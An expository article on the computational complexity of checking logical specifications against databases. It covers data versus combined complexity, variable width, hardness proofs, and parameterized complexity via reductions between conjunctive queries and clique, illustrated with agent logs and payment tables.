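# Checking a short specification against a large object: data complexity, combined complexity and specification size as a parameter

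## The check and three ways to measure its cost

Model checking is the task of deciding whether a given formula is true in a given structure. The formula is usually a rule or question of a line or two, and the structure is usually large, such as a hospital's database, a road network, or a record of everything a program did last month. People who verify hardware and software call the formula a specification. Database researchers call it a query, and they call the same task query evaluation.

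How long the check takes depends on the length of the specification and the size of the structure, but not equally on both. Moshe Vardi's *The Complexity of Relational Query Languages* (1982) introduced the standard way to measure their effects separately.

### A log and a rule

Suppose a company keeps a log of what its software agents do. The log has n = 1,000,000 entries, and each records a time, an actor, an action and an object. The company's one rule is that every deletion of an object must come after an approval of that object by a different actor.

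| Entry | Time | Actor | Action | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:01 | agent A | approve | report.txt |
| 2 | 09:00:04 | agent B | delete | report.txt |
| 3 | 09:00:09 | agent B | approve | notes.txt |
| 4 | 09:00:12 | agent B | delete | notes.txt |

Entry 2 follows the rule because agent A approved the file before agent B deleted it. Entry 4 breaks the rule because the only approval of notes.txt came from the agent that later deleted it.

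A structure is a set of elements together with tables of facts about them. Here the elements are the log entries. The Delete table lists the entries that are deletions (2 and 4), and the Approve table lists 1 and 3. Three more tables hold pairs of entries. Before contains (1,2), because entry 1 is earlier than entry 2. SameObject contains (1,2) and (3,4), and SameActor contains (2,3), (2,4) and (3,4), with each pair listed in one order only. For the full log, Before would have about 500 billion rows, so a program would normally compare two timestamps instead of storing the table. The results below do not depend on such choices, because the sizes differ only by a fixed power of n.

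A first-order formula combines facts from the tables with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "some element" (∃) and "every element" (∀). The company's rule becomes

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Delete}(x)\rightarrow\exists y\,(\text{Approve}(y)\wedge\text{Before}(y,x)\wedge\text{SameObject}(x,y)\wedge\neg\,\text{SameActor}(x,y))\big)$$

The formula requires that for every deletion entry x, some earlier entry y is an approval for the same object by a different actor. *Query Complexity* (2013), a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, describes how to check a formula like this with one loop per variable. The outer loop tries every entry as x, the inner loop tries every entry as y, and the program looks up the facts for each pair. With a million entries, that is at most $10^{12}$ pairs.

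The check always finishes. In *Database Queries*, a lecture on the field, Vardi compares model checking with satisfiability, the problem of whether any structure makes a formula true. No algorithm can decide satisfiability for first-order formulas. Model checking is easier because the structure is already given.

Many questions about a log are simpler than the approval rule. "Did anyone download an object, run it and then delete it?" only asks whether three entries exist that satisfy a list of facts:

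$$\begin{aligned}\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists z\,(&\text{Download}(x)\wedge\text{Run}(y)\wedge\text{Delete}(z)\wedge\text{Before}(x,y)\wedge\text{Before}(y,z)\\&\wedge\text{SameActor}(x,y)\wedge\text{SameActor}(y,z)\wedge\text{SameObject}(x,y)\wedge\text{SameObject}(y,z))\end{aligned}$$

A formula of this kind, with "some" and "and" but no "or", "not" or "every", is a conjunctive query. According to Vardi, these are the most common queries in SQL, the standard database language. Schweikardt, Schwentick and Segoufin (2011) state as a theorem in *Database theory*, a handbook chapter on query languages, that adding facts to the tables can never remove an answer to a conjunctive query. Once the log contains a download, a run and a deletion that fit the pattern, further entries cannot make the pattern disappear. But one more unapproved deletion can change the approval rule from true to false,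 so no conjunctive query can express the rule. Nor can one express "somebody broke the rule", because a missing approval that is later added at its proper, earlier place in the log can make that statement false.

Suppose the company wants to know whether the contents of a secret file reached an outside address through any number of copies. A first-order formula can't express this, because it can follow a chain of copies only up to a fixed length. Fixpoint logic can, because it lets a formula define a new table in terms of itself. Here, the table lists tainted objects, and an object is tainted if it is the secret file or if someone copied it from a tainted object. The computer starts with an empty table and applies the definition to each successive result until nothing changes. Each round before the last adds at least one row, and a table with r columns has room for only $n^r$ rows, so the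 process stops.

All the formulas so far give a yes or a no, but people often prefer a list, such as every deletion that lacked an approval. They can ask for one by dropping the outer "every x" from a formula. Theorists mostly stay with yes/no questions, partly so that the length of the answer does not distort the count. This loses little because, as Schweikardt and colleagues explain, a fast method for yes/no questions generally yields a method for lists that never makes the user wait long between rows.

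### What stays fixed

An oddity in the early results prompted the separate measures. As Vardi recounts it, Ashok Chandra and David Harel showed in 1979 that first-order queries were hard for a class thought to lie well above polynomial time, while fixpoint queries were polynomial. Fixpoint logic contains first-order logic, so the more expressive language appeared easier to evaluate. Both results were correct, but only the analysis of first-order queries let the query grow.

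Ordinary complexity theory measures the time or memory a computation needs against the total length of its input, which obscures the difference between data and query. Vardi's illustration is an input of size $10^9 + 100$, with a billion units of data and a hundred of query. Doubling the data gives $2\cdot10^9+100$ and nearly doubles the total length, while doubling the query gives $10^9+200$ and barely changes it. In practice, though, doubling the query is the greater worry. Krötzsch (2016), in *Database Theory*, makes the same complaint: by total length, a 2-kilobyte query on 2 terabytes of data counts the same as a 2-terabyte query on 2 kilobytes of data.

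Data complexity measures how the resources a check needs grow with the structure while the specification stays fixed. It applies to a company that writes its approval rule once and runs it every night on a longer log. Vardi's example is a trading firm that watches for one price pattern in constantly changing data. Expression complexity measures how those resources grow with the specification while the structure stays fixed. It applies to an investigator who runs many queries on one frozen log, or to analysts who work on the same census for ten years. Combined complexity measures how the resources grow when both the structure and the specification may grow.

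Vardi first called expression complexity "query complexity", and some textbooks still do. He changed the name because this measure depends on how a query is written. For example, the product of ten copies of a table R takes ten symbols written out and far fewer as $R^{10}$. The query is the same, but a bound that grows with the length of the text allows an algorithm more time or memory for the longer version. Data complexity is unaffected because the query text is fixed.

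According to Lanzinger's *Database Theory* (2024), the data complexity of a query language lies in a class if, for every query in the language, the problem of evaluating that query lies in the class. Each query may therefore have its own algorithm and running time.

### The results for three languages

The results use six classes of problems, from small to large.

- AC0: a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates solves the problem with polynomially many gates and a depth that stays constant however long the input is. Such problems are very easy to split among many processors.
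- LOGSPACE: the working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input, enough for a fixed number of bookmarks in the log.
- P: the running time is at most some fixed power of the input length.
- NP: every "yes" has a piece of evidence that a computer can verify in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: the memory is polynomial, and the time may be much longer.
- EXPTIME: the running time is at most 2 raised to a polynomial in the input length.

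Each class contains the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 is smaller than LOGSPACE. They have also proved that algorithms can solve more problems when given exponentially more space or time, so LOGSPACE is smaller than PSPACE and P is smaller than EXPTIME. Whether P differs from NP is open. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

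Schweikardt and colleagues collect the results for the three languages of the previous pages:

| Specification language | Data complexity | Combined complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive queries | in AC0 | NP-complete |
| First-order logic | in AC0 | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixpoint logic | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

Vardi's observation was that combined complexity typically sits one exponential above data complexity. First-order logic goes from inside LOGSPACE to PSPACE, and fixpoint logic from P to EXPTIME. (Conjunctive queries fit less exactly. Nobody has proved that NP is any larger than P, so the true size of that step is unknown.)

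Lanzinger shows where the exponential comes from by counting the memory needed to check first-order formulas. The loops have to remember which entry each variable currently stands for, and a position in a log of a million entries takes 20 bits. The approval rule has two variables, so it needs 40 bits, plus a little for bookkeeping. If the log grows to a billion entries, each position takes 30 bits and the total rises to 60, so the memory is logarithmic in the size of the log. A rule with v variables needs v positions, and v can be nearly as large as the rule itself, so if the rule can grow too, the same algorithm needs memory that is polynomial in the input rather than logarithmic.

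Most of the difficulty comes from the formula. Schweikardt and colleagues point out that the combined complexity of first-order logic is PSPACE-complete even on databases with only two data items. For the same reason, expression complexity usually matches combined complexity, and textbooks often omit it. Dziembowski (1996), in *The Fixpoint Bounded-Variable Queries are PSPACE-Complete*, found an exception: a restricted form of fixpoint logic whose combined complexity is PSPACE-complete but whose expression complexity is provably far lower.

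The exponential gap also has exceptions. In 1995 Vardi showed that it shrinks or vanishes when the number of variables is bounded, however long the formulas are. Under such a bound, the combined complexity of first-order logic drops from PSPACE to P. The approval rule uses only two variables. A formula can reuse a variable once its earlier value is no longer needed, so a much longer rule might also use only two, and it too could be checked in polynomial time.

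### The exponent inside "polynomial"

Database theorists settled on data complexity as their main measure because queries are short. The company's rule is one sentence and its log has a million entries, so treating the sentence as a constant seems harmless. The results were also encouraging. Koutris notes in *The Computational Complexity of Relational Queries* that people commonly call SQL "embarrassingly parallel" because first-order queries are in AC0. Combined complexity remained in use elsewhere, mainly in verification according to lecture slides from NTUA, the technical university in Athens.

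Some problems can be hard even when the query is fixed. *Getting to the Root* (2026) deals with consistent query answering, which means getting trustworthy answers from a database that contradicts its own constraints. This can be intractable even with both the query and the constraints fixed. For ordinary query evaluation, *Lower Bounds for Conjunctive Query Evaluation* (2025) calls combined complexity very pessimistic. It criticizes data complexity as too optimistic, because that measure puts all first-order queries in the same easy class and so blurs real differences between them.

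Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1997) raised this objection in *On the Complexity of Database Queries*, where they found neither measure satisfactory. They agreed that combined complexity treats a tiny query and a huge database too much alike. They objected to data complexity because it counts a language as polynomial even if the exponent grows with the query. A language has polynomial data complexity if each query Q can be evaluated in time about $n^{f(Q)}$ for some exponent f(Q), and in the known algorithms f(Q) did grow with the query. People took such results to mean that query evaluation was manageable, because polynomial algorithms had generally turned out to have reasonable exponents. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis replied that when n is huge, even a short query can make a running time of $n^{f(Q)}$ impractical.

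The running example supports them. At a billion lookups a second, two nested loops over the log take about 17 minutes. The download-run-delete pattern has three variables, so it needs three loops, which take about 32 years. A fourth variable would increase the time to 32 million years. The circuits behind the AC0 result have the same problem. Koutris builds one for a conjunctive query with a gate for every way of assigning elements to variables and a single "or" gate on top. The circuit is only two levels deep, but for the three-variable pattern it has $10^{18}$ gates.

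A program that first sorts the log by object, instead of running the loops as they stand, would answer both questions quickly unless a few objects dominate the log. But that shortcut depends on these particular rules, and real systems do not always find one. Lanzinger reports times for SparkSQL, a widely used query engine, on counting the paths of a given length in a graph. Paths of three edges took 6.3 seconds, four took 51 and five took 401; at six the system ran out of memory. Each extra edge added one variable and multiplied the time by about eight. An evaluation method suited to queries of this shape took between 1.6 and 2.2 seconds at each of the four lengths, so the growth was avoidable, at least for paths.

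Papadimitriou and Yannakakis wanted a running time of the form $f(k)\cdot n^c$, where k is the length of the specification, n is the size of the data, and c is a constant that is the same for every specification. The factor f(k) may be very large, but a longer specification never raises the exponent on n. They had a precedent in verification, where engineers check a program against a formula of linear temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events. That problem is PSPACE-complete in combined complexity, yet there is an algorithm whose time is exponential in the length of the formula and only linear in the size of the program. Since the formulas are short and the programs long, the exponential growth is in the smaller input.

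For fixpoint logic, no algorithm can take the length of the rule out of the exponent for every rule. Vardi proved in 1982 that a computer can evaluate some fixpoint queries, of length polynomial in k, in time $n^k$ but not in time $n^{k-1}$. Nobody has such a proof for conjunctive queries or first-order formulas, and one would settle a famous open problem in each case, by showing that P differs from NP for conjunctive queries and from PSPACE for first-order formulas. An algorithm better than the loops might therefore still take the length out of the exponent for every rule of these two kinds, and the question is whether one exists or whether there is good reason to think that none does.

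## Estimating the cost from the specification

Two general algorithms can check any first-order formula. Each takes time proportional to a power of n, and the formula alone determines that power, so a person can estimate the worst case before seeing any data. For the download-run-delete pattern on the million-entry log, one algorithm takes 32 years and the other takes about half an hour.

### Nested loops

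The direct algorithm is the nested loops of the previous section, one for each quantifier ("some element" or "every element"). Lanzinger writes it as two procedures that call each other. The procedure for "some element x" checks the rest of the formula with each element in turn as x, and returns "true" at the first success or "false" if there is none. The procedure for "every element x" returns "false" at the first failure or "true" if there is none. Once every variable stands for an element, the program looks up the facts and combines the answers with "and", "or" and "not".

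A worst-case estimate has to assume that the loops run to the end, as they do whenever a search finds no match. On some inputs, the check can stop early. For example, if the first entry in the log is a deletion, no earlier entry can have approved it, so the approval rule fails after a single pass of the inner loop.

Nested loops multiply the time, while consecutive loops only add to it. If the quantifiers are nested at most q deep, the time is about |φ| · n^q, where |φ| is the length of the formula. The check needs little memory, which *Advances in Algorithmic Meta Theorems* (2024) puts at about y · log n for a formula with y quantifiers.

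### Working from the inside out

Nested loops repeat a lot of work. In the download-run-delete pattern, the program picks a download x and a run y, then searches the log for a later deletion z of the same object by the same actor. Whether such a deletion follows y does not depend on x, but the program repeats the search every time x changes.

Bottom-up evaluation avoids this by working out each part of the formula once and storing the result. A variable is free in a part of a formula if no quantifier within that part introduces it. For each part, the program builds a table with one column per free variable, and the rows are all the combinations of elements that make the part true. It starts with the smallest parts:

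1. For a fact such as Approve(y), it copies the table from the structure.
2. For "not", it takes every combination that is missing from the table.
3. For "and", it joins the rows of two tables that agree on the variables they share. For "or", it fills in any missing columns with every possible element and keeps the rows of both tables.
4. For "some element y", it deletes column y. For "every element y", it keeps only the combinations that appear with every possible y.

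On the four-entry log, the inner part of the approval rule requires an earlier approval y of the same object as x by a different actor. Only the pair x = 2, y = 1 satisfies this, so its table has one row. Deleting column y leaves a one-column table containing only entry 2. The next part, "if x is a deletion, then x has such an approval", is true of entries 1 and 3, which are not deletions, and of entry 2, which has an approval. Entry 4 is missing from the resulting table, so "every x" fails and entry 4 is the deletion that broke the rule.

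Potsakis (2020), in *Descriptive Complexity*, defines the width of a formula (w here) as the largest number of free variables in any of its parts, and proves that bottom-up evaluation takes time of about |φ| · n^w. The formula has at most |φ| parts. Each part has at most w free variables, so its table has at most n^w rows, and building it takes roughly one pass over that many combinations.

The approval rule has width 2. The download-run-delete pattern has width 3 as the previous section wrote it, because all its facts stand in one list where x, y and z are all free. But no fact mentions both x and z, so the search for z can move inward:

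$$\begin{aligned}\exists x\,\exists y\,(&\text{Download}(x)\wedge\text{Run}(y)\wedge\text{Before}(x,y)\wedge\text{SameActor}(x,y)\wedge\text{SameObject}(x,y)\\&\wedge\exists z\,(\text{Delete}(z)\wedge\text{Before}(y,z)\wedge\text{SameActor}(y,z)\wedge\text{SameObject}(y,z)))\end{aligned}$$

No part of the new formula has more than two free variables. The program goes through the pairs (y, z) to find every run with a suitable deletion after it, and then through the pairs (x, y). This takes about 33 minutes at a billion steps a second, counting each pair as one step. Evaluating the new formula with nested loops is no faster than before, because its three quantifiers are still nested.

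A small change to the question can undo this reduction. Suppose the company also wants the deletion to come within an hour of the download. The new fact involves x and z, so every pair of variables now appears together in some fact. Whichever quantifier we move inward, its part of the formula still contains all three variables, and the estimate goes back to 32 years.

The width matters far more than anything else in the estimate. These are the times for n^w steps at a billion steps a second:

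| Width w | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 microsecond | 1 millisecond |
| 2 | 1 millisecond | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 1 second | 32 years |
| 4 | 17 minutes | 32 million years |

Doubling the length of a formula roughly doubles the time needed to check it, if the width stays the same. With a million entries, each additional unit of width multiplies the time by a million. Even a computer a thousand times faster would need about 12 days for width 3.

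An algorithm might take 2^k · n steps, where k is the length of the specification and n is the number of entries in the log. At a billion steps per second, it checks a million entries in about one second for k = 10, about 17 minutes for k = 20 and about 35 years for k = 40, so it is impractical for very long specifications. But doubling the log only doubles its running time, while the running time of an n³ algorithm grows eightfold.

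Bottom-up evaluation is faster but uses more memory. A complete table of pairs over a million entries, at one bit per pair, fills 125 gigabytes, whereas two nested loops need little more than 40 bits. Real systems store only the true rows, which are usually far fewer, but intermediate tables can still become huge. Vardi gives the example of five tables whose combination is empty even though the first three combine into a very large one. He compares this to computing a long product that ends in "times 0".

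### Reusing variables

A formula can lower its width by using the same variable again for a new element. Take a structure whose elements are a million files, with a table Copied that contains (x, y) if someone copied file x to file y. The obvious way to write "a chain of k copies leads from a to b" names every file along the way:

$$\exists x_1\cdots\exists x_{k-1}\,(\text{Copied}(a,x_1)\wedge\text{Copied}(x_1,x_2)\wedge\cdots\wedge\text{Copied}(x_{k-1},b))$$

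Counting a and b, this has k+1 variables, all free in the list of facts, so the width is k+1. But after the first copy, the starting file no longer matters and its name is available. A chain of four copies then needs only a, b and x:

$$\exists x\,(\text{Copied}(a,x)\wedge\exists a\,(\text{Copied}(x,a)\wedge\exists x\,(\text{Copied}(a,x)\wedge\text{Copied}(x,b))))$$

Here "∃a" gives the name a to a new file, the second after the start. Longer chains keep alternating between a and x, so three variables are enough for any k and the time is about k · n³. If the investigator fixes the source and target files, these are no longer variables and the width falls to 2. A chain of ten copies then takes nine rounds of 17 minutes, or about two and a half hours, while nested loops would need up to $10^{54}$ steps for the same chain.

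Vardi showed in *On the Complexity of Bounded-Variable Queries* (1995) that first-order logic has polynomial combined complexity when the number of variables is fixed. The bottom-up bound explains why, since a formula with at most v variables in total has no part with more than v free variables. Schweikardt and colleagues add that the problem is complete for P for two or more variables. According to Dziembowski, the restriction corresponds to database programmers' existing practice of avoiding large intermediate results. They delete a column as soon as nothing later in the query needs it, which in a formula amounts to making a variable available for reuse.

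The number of variables is still the exponent, though, and a short formula can have more of them than a long one. Immerman (1980), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for First Order Expressibility*, wanted a short way to write "a chain of at most m steps leads from x to y". Such a chain exists if some midpoint z is at most m/2 steps from both ends. Writing out both halves would double the formula at every stage, so Immerman used "every" to state the two halves at once:

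$$P_m(x,y)=\exists z\,\forall u\,\forall v\,\big(((u=x\wedge v=z)\vee(u=z\wedge v=y))\rightarrow\exists x\,\exists y\,(x=u\wedge y=v\wedge P_{m/2}(x,y))\big)$$

The pair (u, v) stands first for (x, z) and then for (z, y), and the shorter formula appears only once. About 20 stages cover chains of up to a million steps, so the whole formula has a few hundred symbols, where the step-by-step version would have millions. But it has five variables, and its bound of n⁵ is millions of times larger than that of the longer formula with three. (An ordinary graph search would beat both, but it only answers questions about chains.)

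In some rules, no variable can be reused. Immerman proved that "there are k elements, each linked to all the others" takes k variables to express if the formula cannot refer to an ordering of the elements. When the formula introduces the last element, it must still refer to all the earlier ones. According to Vardi, no algorithm can determine, for every first-order query, the fewest variables needed to express it.

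### Variables that do no work

Sometimes most of the variables in a query are redundant. Let Sent(x, y) mean that person x sent a message to person y, and suppose someone asks whether there are three senders and three recipients such that each sender wrote to each recipient. Written as a conjunctive query, this question has six variables and nine facts. Nested loops over a million people would take about $3\cdot10^{19}$ years.

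The query can be answered much faster, because it doesn't require the three senders, or the three recipients, to be different people. A single message from Ann to Bob makes it true, with Ann as all three senders and Bob as all three recipients, so the program only has to check whether the table has any rows. Chandra and Merlin (1977) opened *Optimal Implementation of Conjunctive Queries in Relational Data Bases* with a query of this form, which they admitted was contrived.

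Chandra and Merlin's general method merges variables. A merger is safe if it turns every fact in the query into a fact the query already contained and doesn't change any variables whose values the user wants to see. In the example, replacing all the senders with one of them and all the recipients with one of them turns the nine facts into the single fact Sent(x, y), which was already one of them. Chandra and Merlin proved that safe mergers always lead to a smallest equivalent query, which is unique apart from the names of its variables.

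Finding the smallest equivalent query is NP-hard, but the time it takes depends only on the query. Chandra and Merlin argued that the search is worthwhile because queries are usually much shorter than databases. It makes sense to minimize the query before counting its variables. Merging can't reduce the number of variables in the pattern of download, run and quick deletion, because each of its three variables stands for a different kind of entry.

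### A long query on six rows

So far the structure has been large and the formula short. With a long enough formula, a tiny structure is already hard.

The three-colouring problem is to colour each point of a graph red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The problem is NP-complete. Potsakis shows how to turn any graph into a conjunctive query on one fixed structure. The structure's elements are the three colours, and its only table, Different, has six rows: (red, green), (red, blue), (green, red), (green, blue), (blue, red) and (blue, green).

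The query has a variable $x_i$ for each point i of the graph and a fact Different($x_i$, $x_j$) for each line between points i and j. For four points with a line between every two of them, it is

$$\begin{aligned}\exists x_1\,\exists x_2\,\exists x_3\,\exists x_4\,(&\text{Different}(x_1,x_2)\wedge\text{Different}(x_1,x_3)\wedge\text{Different}(x_1,x_4)\\&\wedge\text{Different}(x_2,x_3)\wedge\text{Different}(x_2,x_4)\wedge\text{Different}(x_3,x_4))\end{aligned}$$

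This query is false, because four points would need four different colours. Without the last fact, the query is true, because $x_1$ can be red, $x_2$ green, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ both blue.

For every graph, the translated query is true exactly when the graph has a valid colouring. If the graph has a valid colouring, each variable can take the colour of its point. The two ends of every line then have different colours, so every fact is in the table and the query is true. Conversely, if the query is true, some choice of colours for the variables satisfies all the facts. Giving each point the colour of its variable then colours the graph so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

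The query has one variable per point and one fact per line, so a computer can write it in time proportional to the size of the graph. A polynomial-time algorithm for conjunctive queries on this six-row table would therefore solve three-colouring in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Conjunctive queries are also in NP, because a computer can quickly check a proposed list of values for the variables. Their expression complexity is therefore NP-complete.

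Chandra and Merlin had already proved that the combined complexity is NP-complete. They made the graph the database and used the query to ask for a set of points that are all linked to one another, so the data grew along with the query, whereas in the colouring proof the data never changes. On a graph of 50 points with no valid colouring, loops that look up the facts only after choosing all 50 colours would try $3^{50}$ combinations, which would take about 23 million years at a billion per second. Cleverer methods are much faster on many graphs, but no known method is polynomial on all of them.

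### Two elements and both quantifiers

For full first-order logic, the previous section gave the result that model checking is PSPACE-complete even on two elements. The proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas, in which each variable is either true or false and "some" or "every" introduces it. One example is "for every p there is some q such that exactly one of them is true":

$$\forall p\,\exists q\,((p\vee q)\wedge(\neg p\vee\neg q))$$

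The quantified Boolean formula "for every p there is a q such that p and q have different truth values" is true, since q can always be the opposite of p. With the quantifiers swapped, it is false, because a single q would have to be the opposite of both values of p. Deciding whether quantified Boolean formulas are true is PSPACE-complete.

The fixed structure has the elements 0 and 1 and a table U that contains only 1. To translate a quantified Boolean formula, replace each variable p with the fact U(x), where x is a new variable over the two elements, and keep everything else. The example becomes

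$$\forall x\,\exists y\,((U(x)\vee U(y))\wedge(\neg U(x)\vee\neg U(y)))$$

The two formulas always agree, which can be shown by working up from their smallest parts. Let x be 1 when p is true and 0 when p is false, so U(x) is true exactly when p is. If parts agree with their translations, so do their combinations with "and", "or" and "not". A Boolean formula that starts with "some p" is true if the rest of it is true for at least one of the two truth values, and "some x" ranges over exactly the two matching elements. The same argument works for "every".

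The translation is about as long as the original, so first-order model checking is PSPACE-hard on this structure. Nested loops need only polynomial memory, so the problem is also in PSPACE and therefore PSPACE-complete. Chandra and Merlin stated this result in 1977 for a two-element database with a single one-row table. Krötzsch uses two tables, one containing only 1 and the other only 0, and replaces "not p" with a fact from the second table. The translated formula then contains no "not", so the difficulty comes from mixing "some" with "every".

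The proof is consistent with Vardi's result on bounded variables because the translation uses as many variables as the original formula. On a structure with two elements, bottom-up evaluation of a formula φ of width w takes about |φ| · 2^w steps. At a billion steps per second, the factor 2^w alone amounts to 13 days for width 50 and about 40 trillion years for width 100.

A check can therefore be infeasible even on a tiny table if the rule has hundreds of variables, as a rule generated by a program might. Both proofs need a specification as long as the hard problem it encodes, so they don't rule out fast checks of short rules on large logs. Even if P and NP differ, an algorithm might still check every conjunctive query in 3^k · n steps, where k is the length of the rule and n is the number of entries. For a rule of length 10 and a million entries, that would take about a minute.

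## Why the length of the specification stays in the exponent

Nobody has found an algorithm that checks every conjunctive query in $3^k\cdot n$ steps, or in any other time that keeps k out of the exponent of n. Probably nobody will, because such an algorithm would also keep k out of the exponent for the clique problem, which researchers have tried and failed to do for decades.

Mihalis Yannakakis raised the question in a 1995 survey of database theory. Grohe, Schwentick and Segoufin (2001), in *When is the evaluation of conjunctive queries tractable?*, credit him as the first to suggest using parameterized complexity, then a young branch of complexity theory, to measure how hard queries are to evaluate. Downey, Fellows and Taylor (1997) presented an answer in *The parameterized complexity of relational database queries* at a conference in December 1996, and Papadimitriou and Yannakakis followed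 with theirs in May 1997. Both teams concluded that the length of the query very probably has to stay in the exponent.

### One exponent for every length

In a parameterized problem, every input comes with a number k, called the parameter. In model checking, the parameter is usually the length of the specification. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time at most $f(k)\cdot n^c$, where f is a computable function and c is a constant.

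The constant c has to be the same for every k, so nested loops that take $n^k$ steps don't show that a problem is FPT.

Two questions about payments show the difference. Suppose an auditor has a list of a million payments and wants to know whether some set of k accounts includes at least one party to every payment. This is the vertex cover problem. With n accounts, trying every set of k takes about $n^k$ steps, but a branching search is much faster. It picks any payment on the list and tries each of the two accounts in turn, since at least one must be in the set. After choosing an account, it crosses out all that account's payments, picks any remaining payment and branches again. No branch makes more than k choices, so the search needs at most about $2^{k+1}$ passes over the list. For k = 10 that is about two billion steps, or two seconds at a billion steps a second.

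Now suppose the auditor wants k accounts that all paid one another. In a graph with a point for each account and a line between any two accounts that paid each other, these accounts form a clique of size k, which is a set of k points with a line between every two. The branching method doesn't work here, because a payment picked from the list may not involve any account in the clique. *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* (Marx, 2021) contrasts the same two problems. Vertex cover is FPT, while the best known algorithms for clique are faster than trying every set of k points but still have k in the exponent.

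### Reductions and the class W[1]

A parameterized reduction shows that one problem is at least as hard as another. It is an algorithm that turns any input of problem A, with size n and parameter k, into an input of problem B with a new parameter k′, under three conditions:

1. The two inputs have the same answer.
2. The translation takes time at most $h(k)\cdot n^s$, for some computable function h and constant s.
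3. The new parameter k′ is at most g(k), for some computable function g, however large n is.

If B is FPT, then so is A. The translated input has size at most $h(k)\cdot n^s$, since the algorithm can't write more symbols than it takes steps. If an algorithm for B takes time $f(k')\cdot N^c$ on inputs of size N, where f never decreases, then translating the input and solving it takes at most

$$h(k)\cdot n^s+f(g(k))\cdot\big(h(k)\cdot n^s\big)^c$$

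The exponents of n in this expression are s and sc, and neither depends on k.

Ordinary polynomial-time reductions don't have to bound the new parameter in terms of the old one, and many don't. For example, take a graph with n points and build a new graph on the same points, joining two points exactly when the old graph doesn't. This takes only about $n^2$ steps and turns the clique problem into vertex cover, because the old graph has a clique of size k exactly when some n − k points of the new graph touch all its lines. But with 1,000 accounts and k = 5, the new parameter is 995, and the fast vertex cover search above would need about $2^{996}$ passes, far too many to be useful for finding cliques.

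W[1] is the class of all problems that have a parameterized reduction to clique. A problem is W[1]-hard if clique has a parameterized reduction to it, and W[1]-complete if it is also in W[1]. (Rod Downey and Michael Fellows, who introduced the class, defined it with logical formulas. Their problem was to decide whether setting exactly k variables to "true" satisfies a formula whose clauses have at most three variables each. They proved that clique is complete for the class, so both definitions give the same problems.)

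Every FPT problem is in W[1]. If any W[1]-hard problem were FPT, every problem in W[1] would be too, including clique. Most researchers believe that FPT and W[1] differ, but nobody has proved it. In *Database Theory* (2022), Arenas, Barceló, Libkin and colleagues compare the status of this question to that of P versus NP.

### From clique to query

Let the table Exchanged contain both (x, y) and (y, x) whenever accounts x and y have paid each other. A conjunctive query can then ask for four accounts that all paid one another:

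$$\begin{aligned}\exists x_1\,\exists x_2\,\exists x_3\,\exists x_4\,(&\text{Exchanged}(x_1,x_2)\wedge\text{Exchanged}(x_1,x_3)\wedge\text{Exchanged}(x_1,x_4)\\&\wedge\text{Exchanged}(x_2,x_3)\wedge\text{Exchanged}(x_2,x_4)\wedge\text{Exchanged}(x_3,x_4))\end{aligned}$$

For k accounts, the query has k variables and one fact for each pair of them, which makes k(k−1)/2 facts:

$$\exists x_1\cdots\exists x_k\bigwedge_{1\le i<j\le k}\text{Exchanged}(x_i,x_j)$$

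The query is true exactly when the graph has a clique of size k. The members of such a clique satisfy every fact. Conversely, any values that satisfy every fact are k accounts with a line between every two, and these accounts are all different because the table never pairs an account with itself.

The translation copies the graph into a table and writes a query that depends only on k. Arenas and colleagues bound the query's length by a constant times $k^2\log k$, with the logarithm included because variable names get longer as k grows. All three conditions hold, so evaluating conjunctive queries is W[1]-hard.

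Chandra and Merlin had used the same idea to prove NP-completeness twenty years earlier. It works for parameterized complexity too because the large graph becomes the data and only the small number k goes into the query. The three-colouring proof of the previous section isn't a parameterized reduction, because it writes the whole graph into the query, whose length then grows with the graph.

A query for five accounts that all paid one another has ten facts, one for each pair. At a billion steps per second, an algorithm taking $3^k\cdot n$ steps, where k is the number of facts, would search a million accounts for such a group in about a minute, while five nested loops could take 32 trillion years.

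### From query to clique

The hardness proof leaves open whether conjunctive queries are even harder than clique. They are not, because a translation also exists in the other direction. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis sketched it with a logical formula that has a true-or-false variable for each way of matching a fact of the query to a row of the data. The same matches can serve as the points of a graph. For a query with m facts, the construction is:

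1. Draw a point for each pair of a fact in the query and a row that matches it.
2. Draw a line between two points if they belong to different facts and their rows agree on every variable the facts share.
3. Look for a clique of size m.

A row matches a fact if it is in the right table and fits the pattern of the variables. Every row of a table Paid matches Paid(x, y), but only a payment from an account to itself matches Paid(x, x).

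Suppose the auditor asks whether somebody paid the same account both directly and through a middleman:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists z\,(\text{Paid}(x,y)\wedge\text{Paid}(y,z)\wedge\text{Paid}(x,z))$$

The table has four payments:

| Row | Payer | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | Bob |
| 2 | Bob | Cat |
| 3 | Ann | Cat |
| 4 | Cat | Dan |

All four rows match all three facts, so the graph has twelve points. Call them A1 to A4 for Paid(x, y), B1 to B4 for Paid(y, z) and C1 to C4 for Paid(x, z). A1 and B2 have a line between them because row 1 and row 2 both make y Bob. A1 and B4 have none, because row 1 makes y Bob and row 4 makes y Cat. The complete list of lines is:

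| Facts | Shared variable | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Paid(x, y) and Paid(y, z) | y | A1–B2, A2–B4, A3–B4 |
| Paid(x, y) and Paid(x, z) | x | A1–C1, A1–C3, A2–C2, A3–C1, A3–C3, A4–C4 |
| Paid(y, z) and Paid(x, z) | z | B1–C1, B2–C2, B2–C3, B3–C2, B3–C3, B4–C4 |

No line joins two points with the same letter, so a clique of size 3 must have one A, one B and one C. Only three lines join an A to a B. A1 and B2 both have a line to C3, which completes a clique. A2 and B4 have no C in common, and neither do A3 and B4. The only clique is therefore A1, B2 and C3. Its rows assign Ann to x, Bob to y and Cat to z, which means that Ann paid Cat both directly and through Bob.

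A3 and B4 stand for a near miss, in which Ann paid Cat and Cat paid Dan. The clique would need a direct payment from Ann to Dan, and the table has none.

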